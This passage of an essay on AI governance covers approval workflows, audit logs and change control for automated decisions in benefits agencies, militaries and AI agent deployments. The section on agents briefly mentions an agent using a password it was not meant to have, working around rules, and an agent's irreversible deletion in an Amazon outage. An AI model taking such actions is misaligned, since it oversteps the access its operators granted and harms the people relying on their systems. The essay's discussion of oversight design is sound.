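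A hold also has to withstand pressure to release it. Commanders at Minab reportedly ignored general warnings, so they might have dismissed a note about a single building too. Releasing a hold should require a named person to write down what they checked. If an organisation punishes staff for using a stop button, they will soon avoid using it.

Records should name whoever made a choice. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. But in the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the explicit duty to identify the people who verified a result applies only to remote biometric identification. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, an escalation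 route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

A log that records only who clicked would make it easy to blame the most junior person. The log should also record who asked for the change, which target was in force, and the old and new values. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short given that Fox testified about his March 2025 prompt on humanities grants ten months after writing it.

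Finally, whoever sets the threshold should not have to meet an activity target that the threshold affects. In the benefits office, the investigations team could have a target for completed cases while a separate team sets the threshold and is responsible for its precision. The director could still ask for more flags, but would have to ask people who gain nothing by agreeing. This separation is weaker if both teams report to the same director. At the Dutch benefits division, the same management both had to earn back €25 million a year and chose to read the law strictly, which brought in large sums.

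### An approver's eight hours

Every rule that requires approval takes up someone's time. If an approver in a benefits agency receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day, they have 144 seconds for each one, without a break. That may be enough to confirm a name and an amount, but it isn't enough to question a change in the threshold.

Of the 200 requests, 195 concern one claimant each. Four are batches of 100 claimants each, and one is a threshold change that will flag 400 more people a month. These five requests affect 800 of the 995 claimants, or about 80%, yet the approver spends 12 minutes of the day on all five.

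Now suppose only threshold changes and batches of more than 50 need approval. Caseworkers decide the other 195 cases themselves, and the approver may check ten of them at random afterwards.

| Rule | Requests to approve | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 200 | 144 seconds |
| Approve threshold changes and batches over 50 | 5 | 96 minutes |
| The same, with ten random checks of 12 minutes | 5 | 72 minutes |

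With 72 minutes, the approver can read the sample of newly flagged claims and phone the person who wants the change. However, the agency will miss some mistakes in individual cases. If caseworkers get 5% of the 195 wrong, they make about ten wrong decisions a day. If the hurried approver used to catch a fifth of those, two more a day now get through, or about 40 in a month of 20 working days. But if the extra time leads the approver to refuse the threshold change, she keeps 320 honest claimants from coming under suspicion every month.

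The agency should still do what it can for those 40 people, for example by giving them a quick appeal. It also has to put the limit of 50 under the same change control as the other thresholds. If a manager lowers the limit to five and the number of requests rises to 40, the approver is back to 12 minutes for each. If the manager raises it to 500, all four batches go through without approval.

### Permissions for agents

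AI agents can make the approver's problem much worse. If a developer runs ten agents that each ask for permission 200 times a day, she has 14.4 seconds for each request in an eight-hour day. The same solution applies here. She lets the agents edit files in a test project without asking, and spends her time reviewing actions that could delete a thousand customer records or give an agent more access.

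A system must then be able to identify whose authority an agent is using. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose extending the login standards that websites already use, so that an agent carries credentials showing who sent it and what it may do. They also propose translating a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit. If such an agent assigns work to a second agent, it should be able to pass on only permissions it has. But a company can't determine from the credentials whether the employee should have had the right to delete the database.

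A company can also set requirements for how the model behaves, such as accepting shutdown and failing at a task rather than working around a rule. These would help when an agent finds a password it was not meant to use. They would not necessarily have helped with Amazon's outage, where the engineer's role allowed the deletion, so the agent had no rule to work around.

Companies already have rules for powerful employees that they could apply to agents. A bank doesn't let one trader both make a large payment and approve it, however much it trusts him. It should be at least as careful with an agent that can make a thousand payments in a morning. The company also has to decide who can stop the agent in the middle of a task, and anyone who can see the damage happening is a good candidate.

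Approval based on total effect suits agents too. A company could require one review before a few developers try a new agent, another before all staff may use it, and a third before it deals with customers, because each step exposes more people to its mistakes. A stop order can limit a long series of mistakes, but if it takes 30 seconds to reach an agent that takes one action a second, the agent can take 30 more actions first. A single irreversible deletion can be finished before the order arrives, so the company has to block it in advance.

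### Delay, overload and lost judgement

Managers will object that approval takes time. In the benefits office, the lower threshold would catch 80 more fraudulent claims a month, so a two-day check would delay the discovery of about five. Avoiding 320 false accusations is well worth that delay. In a war, a two-day delay can get soldiers killed, and an army may need to act before the check is finished.

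An emergency route can deal with this by letting a junior officer change a setting at once, with the change expiring after 48 hours unless someone with more authority confirms it. The expiry matters because temporary changes tend to stay, as Meta's lower thresholds did in late 2023. An organisation should also count how often staff use the emergency route, because if they use it for most changes, the normal rule no longer exists in practice.

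A more serious worry is that superiors will rubber-stamp too. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that an overloaded superior loses real authority to subordinates, and a longer queue of requests makes this worse. The benefits agency's rule helps only because it cuts the number of requests from 200 to five. Requiring approval before a change takes effect also helps. In the model, nothing happens when neither side is informed. With this requirement, the same would be true of a new threshold or list, but not of the system already running.

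A high approval rate doesn't prove that a superior is rubber-stamping. Rumsfeld may have approved more than 50 strikes without much thought, or his commanders may have proposed only strikes they could defend. An organisation can test its approvers by occasionally submitting a fictitious request with an obvious flaw, which the software will never carry out. If they approve most of these requests, the organisation should reduce their workload or stop describing their signature as a safeguard.

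Even a careful superior may want the same thing as the subordinate. A colonel who needs more targets will probably approve a list of 1,200 names, and DOGE wanted to cancel the humanities grants. Internal approval then mostly produces evidence for a court, a parliament or a journalist. That evidence can still matter. The judge who ruled the grant cancellations unlawful relied heavily on DOGE's emails and spreadsheets.

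The last objection is that more rules will suppress the judgement that makes frontline staff useful. Allegheny's call screeners corrected many wrong scores because they could act on what they heard on the phone. If they had needed a manager's signature to override a score, they would probably have overridden fewer. This is a good reason to let staff decide single cases without approval and to require it only for choices that affect many people at once.

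Frontline staff can be harsh or wrong, though. Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. To find such patterns, an agency can record each override with a short reason and compare the results across groups every month. The same record can help it spot a faulty tool. If staff keep investigating families with low scores and write "long history, score looks wrong", the agency should check the database.
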